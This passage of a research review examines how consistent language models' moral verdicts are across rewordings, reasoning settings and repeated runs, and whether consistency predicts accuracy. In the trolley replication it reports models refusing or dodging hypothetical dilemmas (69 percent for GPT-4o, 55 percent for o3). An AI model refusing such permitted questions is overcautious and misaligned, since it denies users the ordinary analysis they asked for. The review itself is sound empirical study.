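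The record should include the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the first and last requests. The provider matters because the same model can change at one provider but not another. Chauvin and colleagues detected a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service between June and December 2025, but none in the dated version of GPT-4o that they tracked at OpenAI over the same months.

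## What reasoning before answering changes

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. This could make moral verdicts more consistent, because a model that works out which facts matter may depend less on how the question presents them. It could also make them less consistent, because the model samples its reasoning at random, and two chains of reasoning about the same text can reach different verdicts.

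If $r$ is a chain of reasoning, the probability of a verdict $v$ on a wording $x$ is

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, r)$$

Suppose that 30 percent of the reasoning chains for wording C of the Dana dilemma lead to "wrong", the rest lead to "not wrong", and the model is certain of its verdict by the end of every chain. Two runs will still disagree 42 percent of the time, just as they would if the model answered "wrong" with probability 0.3 without reasoning, because the randomness is now in the reasoning. A high probability for the verdict after one chain is therefore no evidence that the model would reach it again. Reasoning makes repeated verdicts steadier only if more of the chains reach the same verdict, and it reduces the effect of wording only if chains for different wordings reach the same verdict more often.

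The content of a model's reasoning can affect its answer. In *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, researchers replaced the reasoning of three open models with arguments that human experts had written for one action or the other. This changed some of the models' final choices.

### Prompts, formats and reasoning modes

Researchers get models to reason in several ways, and results from one may not carry over to another.

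The oldest way to make a model reason before answering is to prescribe steps in the prompt. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had models identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, look at several perspectives, and then judge. A second model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories. The leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58 percent of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16 to 18 percent of answers. Different theories can support the same verdict, so these changes don't show that the verdicts were unstable. The instruction to consider several perspectives also invites some switching. Prescribed steps can also lower accuracy, as a five-step procedure did for GPT-4.1 in ProMoral-Bench.

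A simpler way is to ask for the explanation before the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that this changed 22.8 percent of ordinary models' verdicts and raised the share that blamed everyone or no one from 15.2 to 20.5 percent. The order therefore matters, but these figures don't show which order gives more consistent verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) has evidence on that from a task outside ethics, in which models judged which of two answers was better. When the models didn't explain first, their judgments became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly.

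Developers train newer models to reason at length before answering, and users can often turn this reasoning on or set how much effort it should take. A difference between a reasoning model and another model may come from other parts of their training. Comparing one model with its reasoning off and on avoids this problem because the weights stay the same.

### Five models with reasoning off and on

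Madur made the cleaner comparison, putting 100 scenarios to five models three times in each mode. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Consistent pairs, reasoning off | Consistent pairs, reasoning on | Verdicts that differed between modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6% |
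| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9% |

Gemini's reasoning can't be turned off completely, so its two modes were "minimal" and "low". Claude's 33 tokens of reasoning amount to a sentence or two, so its results are weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do.

Ten pairs can reveal only very large effects. A model that changed its verdict on 26 percent of all such pairs would have about a 5 percent chance of giving consistent verdicts on all ten, since $0.74^{10} = 0.049$. If a model is consistent on nine, the 95 percent interval for its true rate of changed verdicts runs from 0.3 to 45 percent. A paired test of whether reasoning made a difference could reach the usual 5 percent significance threshold only if at least six of the ten pairs changed in the same direction. A researcher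 would need roughly 140 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in changed verdicts from 5 to 15 percent.

Madur acknowledges that these counts are imprecise but still rejects the hypothesis that rewording causes more than a trivial number of flips. The results make it unlikely that any of the models flips on half of such pairs, but they can hardly distinguish a flip rate of 2 percent from one of 20 percent.

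The last column of the table compares the majority verdicts in the two modes. Some would differ even if reasoning had no effect, because the three runs within a mode disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. With two possible verdicts, the majorities of two sets of three runs under identical conditions differ at most two thirds as often as the three runs in a set disagree, or less than 5 percent of the time here. DeepSeek and Qwen exceed that limit, so reasoning probably changed some of their verdicts. The results for Claude and Gemini show no sign of such a change.

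The models also named the ethical theory behind each answer. For every model, that label changed between modes more often than the verdict did, in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the stated rationale more often than the judgment. But the label also varied between runs in the same mode, on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios. Models chose from six labels but only two verdicts, so we would expect the labels to change more often anyway.

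### Did reasoning bring the models closer together?

Reasoning hardly affected how much the five models agreed with one another across all 100 scenarios. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 with reasoning off and 0.79 with it on. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed with reasoning off, alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95 percent interval for the change runs from −0.05 to 0.36, which includes zero.

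A simpler count gives a similar result. On the disputed scenarios, the average number of model pairs that agreed, out of the ten pairs formed by five models, rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Agreement increased on ten scenarios and fell on four. The p-value is 0.026, but Madur notes that the result would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

Some increase would also be expected even if reasoning had no effect, because Madur chose the disputed scenarios based on the models' disagreement in one set of runs. Some of that disagreement was presumably due to chance, so a second set of runs would tend to show less of it. Selection has the opposite effect on the 79 scenarios where all five models had agreed. Alpha there fell from 1.00 to 0.95 because, in each of four scenarios, one model now disagreed with the other four. Running the models again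 with reasoning off would have shown how much of either change to expect from repetition alone.

Reasoning also seemed to make verdicts depend less on who was involved. Madur wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, varying details such as nationality, religion or age. With reasoning on, the share of scenarios in which at least one version got a different verdict fell from 0.30 to 0.10 for DeepSeek and from 0.20 to 0.10 for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and stayed at 0.10 for the other two models. No model's share rose, but each drop amounts to only one or two scenarios, which is weak support for the recommendation to turn reasoning on wherever fairness matters.

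### Re-checking and hard dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B) on 1,200 Reddit texts, some original and some edited. Overall, 19.4 percent of verdicts flipped. They conclude that verdicts still depend on how one asks, even when models reason first, because the rate is close to the 22 to 28 percent they found when they changed the instructions for ordinary models.

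However, it isn't clear what the 19.4 percent measures. The paper presents it as sensitivity to the instructions, but it is close to the 19.3 percent average of the four models' separate rates, which come from an analysis of edits to the stories. Those rates run from 17.2 percent for o3-mini to 22.9 percent for QwQ. If the 19.4 percent is about edits, the obvious comparison is with the 12.4 percent for ordinary models. That comparison would also be unfair to the reasoning models, because the 1,200 texts contain a much larger share of fragile verdicts than the full collection.

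The researchers then examined 9,831 reasoning chains from the three models that expose their reasoning. Another model marked whether each chain re-checked its conclusion, for example by testing it against the facts or considering another reading, and about 46 percent did. A model's verdicts under the three sets of instructions agreed 37.9 percent of the time when it re-checked under all three, compared with 76.2 percent when it never re-checked.

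Hard dilemmas could easily cause both the re-checking and the changed verdicts, so finding the two together does not show that re-checking makes verdicts unstable. When one model re-checked on a dilemma, the others did so on the same dilemma 85.2 percent of the time, which suggests that the dilemma prompts the re-checking. In the invented example below, half of the dilemmas are hard and re-checking has no effect.

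| | Easy dilemmas | Hard dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Model re-checks under all three instructions | 10% | 60% |
| Model never re-checks | 60% | 10% |
| The three verdicts agree, with or without re-checking | 84% | 30% |

In this example, the verdicts agree in 37.7 percent of cases with constant re-checking and 76.3 percent of cases without it, almost exactly the published figures.

A researcher can separate the two explanations by comparing chains of reasoning about the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this for reasoning length in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They collected at least 30 answers to each of a set of difficult science questions, then split each question's answers at the median reasoning length. Errors after longer reasoning were more random, meaning that a larger share of the error came from variation between runs and a smaller share from a preference for one wrong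 answer. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, so hard questions alone can't explain the difference.

But when the researchers raised the reasoning budget, errors became slightly less random. A chain may happen to run long because the model is already unsure between two answers, so giving it a larger budget need not make its errors more random. Hägele and colleagues needed an answer key to separate random from systematic error, but anyone could compare short and long chains on moral dilemmas by measuring how often runs disagree.

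### Which biases shrink

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang ran several models at different reasoning settings, but turning reasoning on didn't always make a model reason. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5 percent of calls, Claude Sonnet 5 on 99.1 percent, and GPT-5.6-Luna on 60.5 percent. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven. A study that compared "off" with "low" for these Claude models would have found no effect of reasoning because the models did almost no reasoning at either setting, so researchers need to report the number of reasoning tokens used as well as the setting.

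Seven models ran both without reasoning and at a setting that produced a substantial amount of it. The table gives the yes-no bias when "yes" is printed first, with negative values showing a lean towards "no". It also gives the spread in a model's stance, measured from −1 to 1, between different forms of a rating question after removing sampling variation.

| Model | Bias, off | Bias, on | Spread, off | Spread, on |
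|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.42 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.22 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.18 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

With reasoning, the spread across question forms fell in all seven models. This is the best evidence here that reasoning makes a judgment depend less on how the question is asked, because the test sampled every form repeatedly and separated the effect of the form from chance. Most of the changes are small, and only Haiku's is clearly larger than the uncertainty. The story stayed the same, so the result applies to changes in the question and the scale, not to paraphrases of the dilemma.

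The biases changed less uniformly. In Sonnet 4.6, the effect of the option's position nearly disappeared (from −0.13 to −0.02), while the effect of the word "no" stayed at about −0.15. Part of that change may be due to drift in the model, which had occurred by the time Huang collected the maximum-reasoning data about two weeks later. Luna's yes-no bias barely changed, but its bias toward affirming when it answered with letters fell from 0.42 to 0.22. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no bias without reasoning, a bias of 0.19 at low effort, and a bias of 0.11 at high effort.

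The average bias can also shrink while the bias on the hardest dilemmas remains. In Huang's logistic model, the bias on a balanced dilemma depends only on susceptibility divided by decisiveness, $m/s$. With reasoning, Haiku's susceptibility fell by 59 percent, but its answers also became more sharply tied to its stance, and the size of the ratio rose from 1.11 to 1.21. The predicted bias on a balanced dilemma is therefore 0.50 without reasoning and 0.54 with it. By this account, reasoning left fewer dilemmas close enough to a tie for the bias to matter, but did not reduce the bias on those that remained.

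The effects of reasoning were also mixed for two open models. Reasoning cut the spread between forms from 0.40 to 0.18 for Qwen3.6-35B but left it unchanged for Nemotron-3-Nano, whose ratings had hardly differed between dilemmas without reasoning. Reasoning did make Nemotron's ratings more varied and closer to those of other models, an improvement that a consistency score alone would not show.

### The trolley replication

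In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, meaning it more often favored sacrificing one person to save five. They asked whether better reasoning might make models more utilitarian. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with newer reasoning models and then changed the prompt.

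The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" One variant reversed the order of "Yes or No", another described the situation, and a third asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The footbridge prompts varied in the same ways but asked about pushing a person off a bridge to stop the trolley. Each model answered each prompt 100 times, and the table gives the percentage of utilitarian answers.

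| Dilemma and model | Original | Order reversed | Described | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini (reasoning) | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
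| Footbridge, o3 (reasoning) | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

The claim about the trolley problem fails. GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers to the original prompt mostly because it refused or gave no clear answer 69 percent of the time. When the prompt described the case or asked about permissibility, GPT-4o was as utilitarian as the reasoning models. GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before answering, was utilitarian even on the original prompt.

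The claim holds only partly for the footbridge problem. Both reasoning models gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o under every prompt, but they gave more than GPT-4o-mini only when the prompt reversed the order or described the case. Their answers also depended heavily on the prompt, as did GPT-4o-mini's, which jumped to 92 percent utilitarian when the question was about permissibility. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning made answers robust on the trolley problem but variable on the footbridge.

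Refusals explain only some of that variation. With the original footbridge prompt, o3 refused 55 percent of the time, said "no" 40 percent and said "yes" 5 percent, so 11 percent of its clear answers were utilitarian. When the prompt described the case, o3 said "yes" 43 percent of the time and refused 30 percent, so at least 61 percent of its clear answers were utilitarian.

The stable answers on the trolley problem are limited evidence of robustness, because the models favored pulling the lever so strongly that a moderate effect of wording would hardly show. The variants also aren't strict paraphrases, since whether someone should act is a different question from whether acting is permissible. That difference could account for GPT-4o-mini's jump. Because the reasoning models are different models from the other two, the experiment can't show that reasoning caused either pattern.

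### More samples, and what flips can show

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put 18 dilemmas to Claude Opus 5, 40 times each at every effort level. Higher effort changed how often the model reasoned, but the share of answers that chose the first of the two actions stayed between 47.9 and 51.0 percent. With 720 answers per level, a shift of more than about five points would probably have been visible. Opposite changes on different dilemmas could cancel out in the pooled share, but the answers to individual dilemmas didn't become more or less one-sided either.

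*ABHBench* (2026) tested whether reordering the options changed models' moral choices. Most models showed no statistically significant order effect in any scenario, but the reasoning models o3 and o3-mini showed one in 9.6 and 8.9 percent of scenarios. The test used a 5 percent threshold, so up to one scenario in twenty could reach significance by chance, and the true effect may be about half as common as these figures suggest. Models that choose the same option every time can't produce such false positives, which may be why so many scored zero.

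More reasoning doesn't consistently push choices in one direction either. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that a model was more likely to put protection first after researchers inserted an argument for doing so into its reasoning. But when they only raised the effort setting, several models put protection first less often, and others showed no steady trend.

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found that reasoning shifted answers in a more consistent direction, toward honesty. They gave models a choice between honesty and deception, such as correcting a manager who praises you for a colleague's work or accepting the praise, and varied how much they stood to lose by being honest. Models recommended honesty about 80 percent of the time when answering directly and more often after reasoning. The researchers also sampled five chains of reasoning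 per scenario at temperature 1. When the first chain led to a deceptive recommendation, the other four often led to an honest one, but initial honest recommendations rarely changed.

Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that deceptive answers are inherently less stable, but simple arithmetic predicts the same result. If two chains are independent draws from the same distribution, "deceptive, then honest" is exactly as likely as "honest, then deceptive". The number of flips in each direction is therefore the same on average, while the number of deceptive starting points is much smaller. If $h$ is the overall share of honest recommendations, then

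$$\frac{\text{flip rate of deceptive answers}}{\text{flip rate of honest answers}} = \frac{h}{1-h}$$

With $h = 0.8$, deceptive answers will flip four times as often as honest ones, whatever the mix of scenarios. The less common verdict in any study will look less stable in this way, such as "not wrong" in a test where most verdicts are "wrong".

Another of their tests is less affected by this problem. They took cases where reasoning reversed the model's direct answer, half towards honesty and half towards deception, and checked which option the model favored after each sentence of its reasoning. The model stayed with the honest option for longer stretches than with the deceptive one, and it switched between the options more often when its reasoning ended in deception.

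## Do consistent models judge better?

Someone choosing a model for moral advice has reason to prefer one whose verdicts rarely change only if steadier verdicts also tend to be better. "Better" could mean that the verdicts match a known answer, match what people think, or come from a generally more capable model, and the evidence differs for each.

### What a changed verdict proves

If a dilemma has one right verdict, two different verdicts on it can't both be right, as Fluri and colleagues argued. This sets a minimum for the error rate. Suppose a model judges every dilemma in two wordings, with error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$, and its verdicts differ on a share $d$ of the dilemmas. Each difference includes at least one mistake, so

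$$\frac{e_A + e_B}{2} \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

A model that changes 20 percent of its verdicts is therefore wrong at least 10 percent of the time. Consistency doesn't put an upper limit on errors, since a model with $d = 0$ could be wrong about every dilemma.

The same arithmetic applies when two models disagree. On the Reddit dilemmas, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that pairs of models gave the same verdict 70.8 percent of the time on average. If every dilemma had one right verdict, the four models would have to be wrong at least 14.6 percent of the time on average. Yet GPT-4.1 almost always repeated its verdict. Asking a second model can therefore expose mistakes that a consistent model would repeat each time it was asked.

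How closely consistency follows accuracy depends on the kind of mistakes a model makes. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and the model gives the right one with probability $p$ each time it answers, whatever the dilemma. Two answers then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 82 percent if the model is right 90 percent of the time and 58 percent if it is right 70 percent of the time. If the model does better than chance, we can calculate its accuracy exactly from how often it agrees with itself. But if its mistakes come from a fixed habit, such as condemning every broken promise, it repeats them every time and we can't detect them by measuring agreement. Real models presumably make both kinds of mistake, in different proportions, so one study can find a strong link between consistency and accuracy while another finds none.

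### Comparing models and comparing dilemmas

Someone choosing between two models wants to know whether the more consistent one is more often right, while someone already using a model wants to know which of its verdicts to doubt. Higher consistency can go with higher accuracy when comparing models but lower accuracy when comparing one model's verdicts, or the reverse, as in this invented example.

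| | Steady model | Wavering model |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers agree, easy dilemmas | 100% | 90.5% |
| Answers that are right, easy dilemmas | 85% | 95% |
| Two answers agree, hard dilemmas | 90.5% | 58% |
| Answers that are right, hard dilemmas | 59% | 70% |

Both models are less consistent and more often wrong on the hard dilemmas, so a changed verdict from either model is a useful warning that it may be wrong. But the more consistent model is wrong more often than the other on both kinds of dilemma, so someone who picked it for its consistency would get worse advice.

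Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found a difference of this kind in medicine. They asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then asked each model whether its own output had that property. A model counted as consistent if it answered yes. They compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, such as leaving out a warning about when to seek urgent care.

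The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions. In their statistical model, a perfectly consistent AI model has roughly three times the odds of making a mistake as one with chance-level consistency. Within a single AI model, however, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66).

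The result across models rests mainly on differences between only ten models, so it is less certain than the analysis's 440 combinations of model and concept might suggest. When Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed only for similarities within each concept, the p-value was below one in a million. When they also allowed for similarities within each model, it rose to 0.036.

The link also depends heavily on one of their 12 tests, in which the model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads could score well on many such tests, and could overlook a missing warning for the same reason. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully separate consistency from a habit of agreeing. Rewording a moral question is a different test, so the finding doesn't imply that models with stable moral verdicts make more mistakes. It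 does show that ranking models by consistency can place worse judges above better ones.

### Questions with known answers

In 2024, Bonagiri and colleagues concluded that consistency and accuracy are independent. They used SaGE, their score for similarity between free-form answers, to measure the consistency of nine models on two tests with answer keys. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and HellaSwag asks which of four continuations of a text makes sense.

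| Model | SaGE, TruthfulQA | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | SaGE, HellaSwag | Accuracy, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.258 | 0.357 | 0.164 | 0.313 |
| OPT-1.3b | 0.258 | 0.260 | 0.162 | 0.537 |
| OPT-2.7b | 0.282 | 0.374 | 0.151 | 0.614 |
| OPT-6.7b | 0.285 | 0.351 | 0.156 | 0.687 |
| OPT-13b | 0.315 | 0.341 | 0.146 | 0.712 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.421 | 0.567 | 0.529 | 0.756 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.577 | 0.343 | 0.289 | 0.781 |
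| Llama 2 7B | 0.452 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.786 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.559 | 0.374 | 0.520 | 0.819 |

The paper reports no significant correlation, but the correlations calculated from this table are 0.28 for TruthfulQA (95 percent interval −0.47 to 0.80) and 0.62 for HellaSwag (−0.07 to 0.91). With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The data are compatible with both no relation and a very strong one, so they can't establish independence.

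The sample is also effectively smaller than nine, because five of the models belong to the OPT family. Within that family, accuracy on HellaSwag more than doubled with size while SaGE fell slightly. The positive correlation comes from the other four models, which scored higher on both measures than any OPT model. The models are all obsolete, and the table is now useful mainly as an example of how little one can learn from a few related models.

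*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found a much clearer link in forecasting. Across several systems, average consistency correlated strongly with accuracy. The best predictors of accuracy were checks on conditional probabilities, which test whether a forecaster's estimates fit together when one event depends on another. Some other checks had little relation to accuracy, so a result for one kind of consistency may not apply to others.

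Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, changed how four models answered multiple-choice questions and measured the effect on accuracy and flips. They counted a flip whenever a model didn't choose the same answer under every rotation of the options. On the MMLU exam questions, GPT-4.1 mini was right 82 percent of the time and flipped on 20 percent of questions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 84 percent of the time and flipped on 23 percent. Llama 3.1 8B was right 59 percent of the time and flipped on 55 percent. Broadly, the more accurate models flipped less.

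Within a model, the two often separated. The table gives changes in percentage points compared with simply asking for the answer.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | +7.3 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, answers before seeing the options | −0.3 | −7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | +6.5 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, program matches its answer to an option | −15.1 | −2.1 |

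In the second row, GPT-4.1 mini answered in its own words, then matched that answer to an option in a separate step. This removed more than a third of its flips without making it more accurate. Llama became more accurate with reasoning, but the small change in its flip rate could easily be due to chance.

Hanna and Feng also tried a method in which the model answered without seeing the options, and a program picked the option whose text was most similar to the answer. The order of the options could not affect the result, so the flip rate was zero. A developer who chose a method by flip rate alone would have picked this one, even though accuracy fell sharply.

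### Are opinions less stable than facts?

Consistency on exam questions may also be a poor guide to consistency on moral ones. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested four families of models on three sets of questions with correct answers and three sets about political opinions and values. They changed the prompts in seven ways at temperature zero and recorded how often a model gave its most common answer to each question. On average, models gave that answer 84.9% of the time when the question had a correct answer and 78.7% of the time when it was about opinions or values.

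| Change to the prompt | Factual | Opinion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Formatting | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

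Most of the gap comes from how the prompt presented the answers. In the last four rows, where the language changes, the averages are 0.939 and 0.917, a difference of only 0.022.

Kamal and colleagues suggest that having a correct answer keeps a model's response stable, whereas an opinion question lets the model treat the order or labels of the options as hints. This is plausible, but the two kinds of question also use different answer scales. Many opinion questions offer degrees of agreement, and a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as much as a move between two unrelated answers to an exam question. They also paraphrased only the instruction, not the question. The study is good evidence that researchers should test the order of the options separately for opinion questions, but weak evidence about reworded dilemmas.

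### Agreement with people

A model can repeat its scores almost perfectly and still agree only weakly with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. The questions were about facts, mathematics, writing and similar subjects, not morality. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3 percent. Their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average of nine human ratings.

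Disagreement among the human raters can't explain why the models' scores differed from theirs, because the average correlation between any two raters was 0.967. The models' errors were largely systematic. On average, Llama's scores were off by 27.7 points and too high by 23.0 points. Llama was also more consistent than the other model and further from the human ratings, but two models are too few to suggest a pattern.

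People often disagree about moral questions, so "matching people" can mean either agreeing with individuals or reproducing the overall split in their answers. If 60 percent of people call an act wrong, a model that always calls it wrong agrees with a randomly chosen person 60 percent of the time. A model that calls it wrong 60 percent of the time reproduces the split, but agrees with a randomly chosen person only 52 percent of the time, since $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. The consistent model therefore scores higher on a test that counts matches with individuals, but lower on one that compares distributions of answers.

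*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) made the second kind of comparison. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. They asked each model at temperature 1 about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments of it, then calculated the difference between the model's and the humans' shares of "acceptable" verdicts.

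The models came close to people when people largely agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the average difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models. That is well above the 0.10 or so that chance would produce if a model reproduced the human split perfectly, since both shares come from only 32 answers. The models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable", when people were evenly divided.

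Models flip their verdicts more often on dilemmas where their own answers vary, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva interpret this as a sign of genuine moral ambiguity. But they measured ambiguity from the models' verdicts, not from the split among Reddit users. If Russo and colleagues are right, a model may be quite steady on a dilemma that divides people, so a stable verdict would be poor evidence that most people share it.

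Russo and colleagues used only one text per dilemma, so they didn't measure how rewording affects divisive cases. They also rewrote the posts to remove the forum's style and kept only the 7.2 percent that a model never recognized as coming from the forum. To settle the question, a study would need to record human votes, repeated verdicts and verdicts on paraphrases for the same dilemmas, and compare them within each model.

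### Oesterheld's experiment

The most direct test of whether consistent models judge better comes from a field close to moral philosophy. Oesterheld used LMCA, a collection of 560 texts that each defend a position on a subject such as decision theory or the risks of AI, and 1,461 arguments against those texts. Epoch AI explains that experts in these fields can rate the quality of an argument even though they may disagree about the conclusions. Oesterheld measured judging error roughly by how often a model ranked two arguments in the opposite order from the experts.

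Oesterheld compared that error with how much a model's ratings changed across the 398 reworded critiques, measured by the corrected squared difference described earlier. A positive correlation means models or prompts with more consistent ratings also made fewer ranking errors.

| What varied | Number | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, leaving out one outlier | 32 | 0.38 (p = 0.030) | 0.36 (p = 0.042) |
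| The model, with the outlier | | 0.19 (p = 0.30) | 0.35 (p = 0.046) |
| Prompt and temperature, GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 (p = 0.0095) | 0.28 (p = 0.0024) |
| Prompt and temperature, Claude Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 (p = 0.78) | 0.13 (p = 0.19) |

The outlier was a small Qwen model, about ten times as inconsistent as the next most inconsistent model. The rank correlation hardly changes when this model is left out, which eases the suspicion that excluding an inconvenient point should raise. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so one extreme value can't dominate it. A modest relation across models therefore seems real. It can't be very strong, as Oesterheld notes, because GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models despite its small size.

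General capability could explain the relation between consistency and good judgment across models. LMCA scores correlate closely with scores on other capability tests, and a researcher who commented on Oesterheld's post reported that consistency across rephrased questions also rises clearly with capability. Newer models may be both more consistent and better at judging arguments without either causing the other.

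The experiments on prompts avoid this problem because the model stays the same. Oesterheld generated the prompts at random from a set of instructions and examples with ratings, and picked a random temperature each time. For GPT-5 Nano, prompts that made the model more consistent also tended to make it a better judge. The correlation was weak, with consistency accounting for only about 6 percent of the variation in judging error. Temperature had no significant relation to either measure, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

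Measurement noise may have hidden a stronger link. Nearly all the GPT-5 Nano settings had overlapping confidence intervals. If half of the variation in each measure were noise, a true correlation of 0.48 would appear as 0.24. Oesterheld leaves open whether more samples and questions would reveal a stronger link.

The result for Haiku 3 neither confirms nor rules out the link. Its 95 percent interval is about −0.17 to 0.22, and the interval for GPT-5 Nano is about 0.06 to 0.40, so the two models could have the same underlying correlation. Nobody can collect more data from Haiku 3 because Anthropic has retired it.

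### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA is now part of a larger index that also scores consistency. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organization, built the index with Anthropic. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes its three tests. LMCA counts for 60 percent of the index. DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory, and ACCoRD, the consistency test, count for 20 percent each.

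ACCoRD asks a model for probabilities or preferences on conceptual questions, each in a separate conversation, and checks whether the answers fit together. If $P(A)$ is the model's probability for a claim, and $P(A \text{ and } B)$ its probability that the claim and another are both true, then

$$P(A) \ge P(A \text{ and } B)$$

Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, and an automated process checked them. Cooper and colleagues approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the index. ACCoRD can detect contradictions that most paraphrase tests would miss, because those tests only require two answers to be the same. However, a model that gave every claim a probability of 0.5 would satisfy the constraint above.

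Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score in August 2026, at 73.6 out of 100, with a margin of error of 2.1. The estimated ceiling is 91, because human ratings on LMCA are too noisy for any model to match them perfectly. The best scores on LMCA and ACCoRD were well below their ceilings, while Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the DTBench questions correctly.

The announcement plots ACCoRD scores over time but doesn't report how they correlate with LMCA or DTBench. The overall index can't be used to test whether consistent models judge better, because it counts consistency as part of good reasoning. Overall scores have risen steadily since late 2024. If the component scores have risen together, they would correlate across models simply because newer models score higher on all of them. A more informative test would compare models of similar capability, or vary the prompt for one model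 as Oesterheld did.

Cooper and colleagues are also fairly cautious about what ACCoRD shows. They consider inconsistency on a set of questions a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning about those questions, but they don't claim that a high score is enough reason to trust it.

### Training a model to be consistent

Oesterheld is mainly interested in consistency as a training signal. Nobody can reliably grade a model's answer to an open philosophical question, but people can often agree that two answers should match, and software can check whether they do for large numbers of answers.

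Given the correlation of 0.24 in the GPT-5 Nano result, we would expect the most consistent of 116 prompts to have a judging error about 0.6 standard deviations below average. The prompt with the lowest measured error would be about 2.6 below. So selecting prompts for consistency would probably help a little. But training can change a model much more than choosing among ordinary prompts does, and can push it towards answers that no ordinary prompt would produce.

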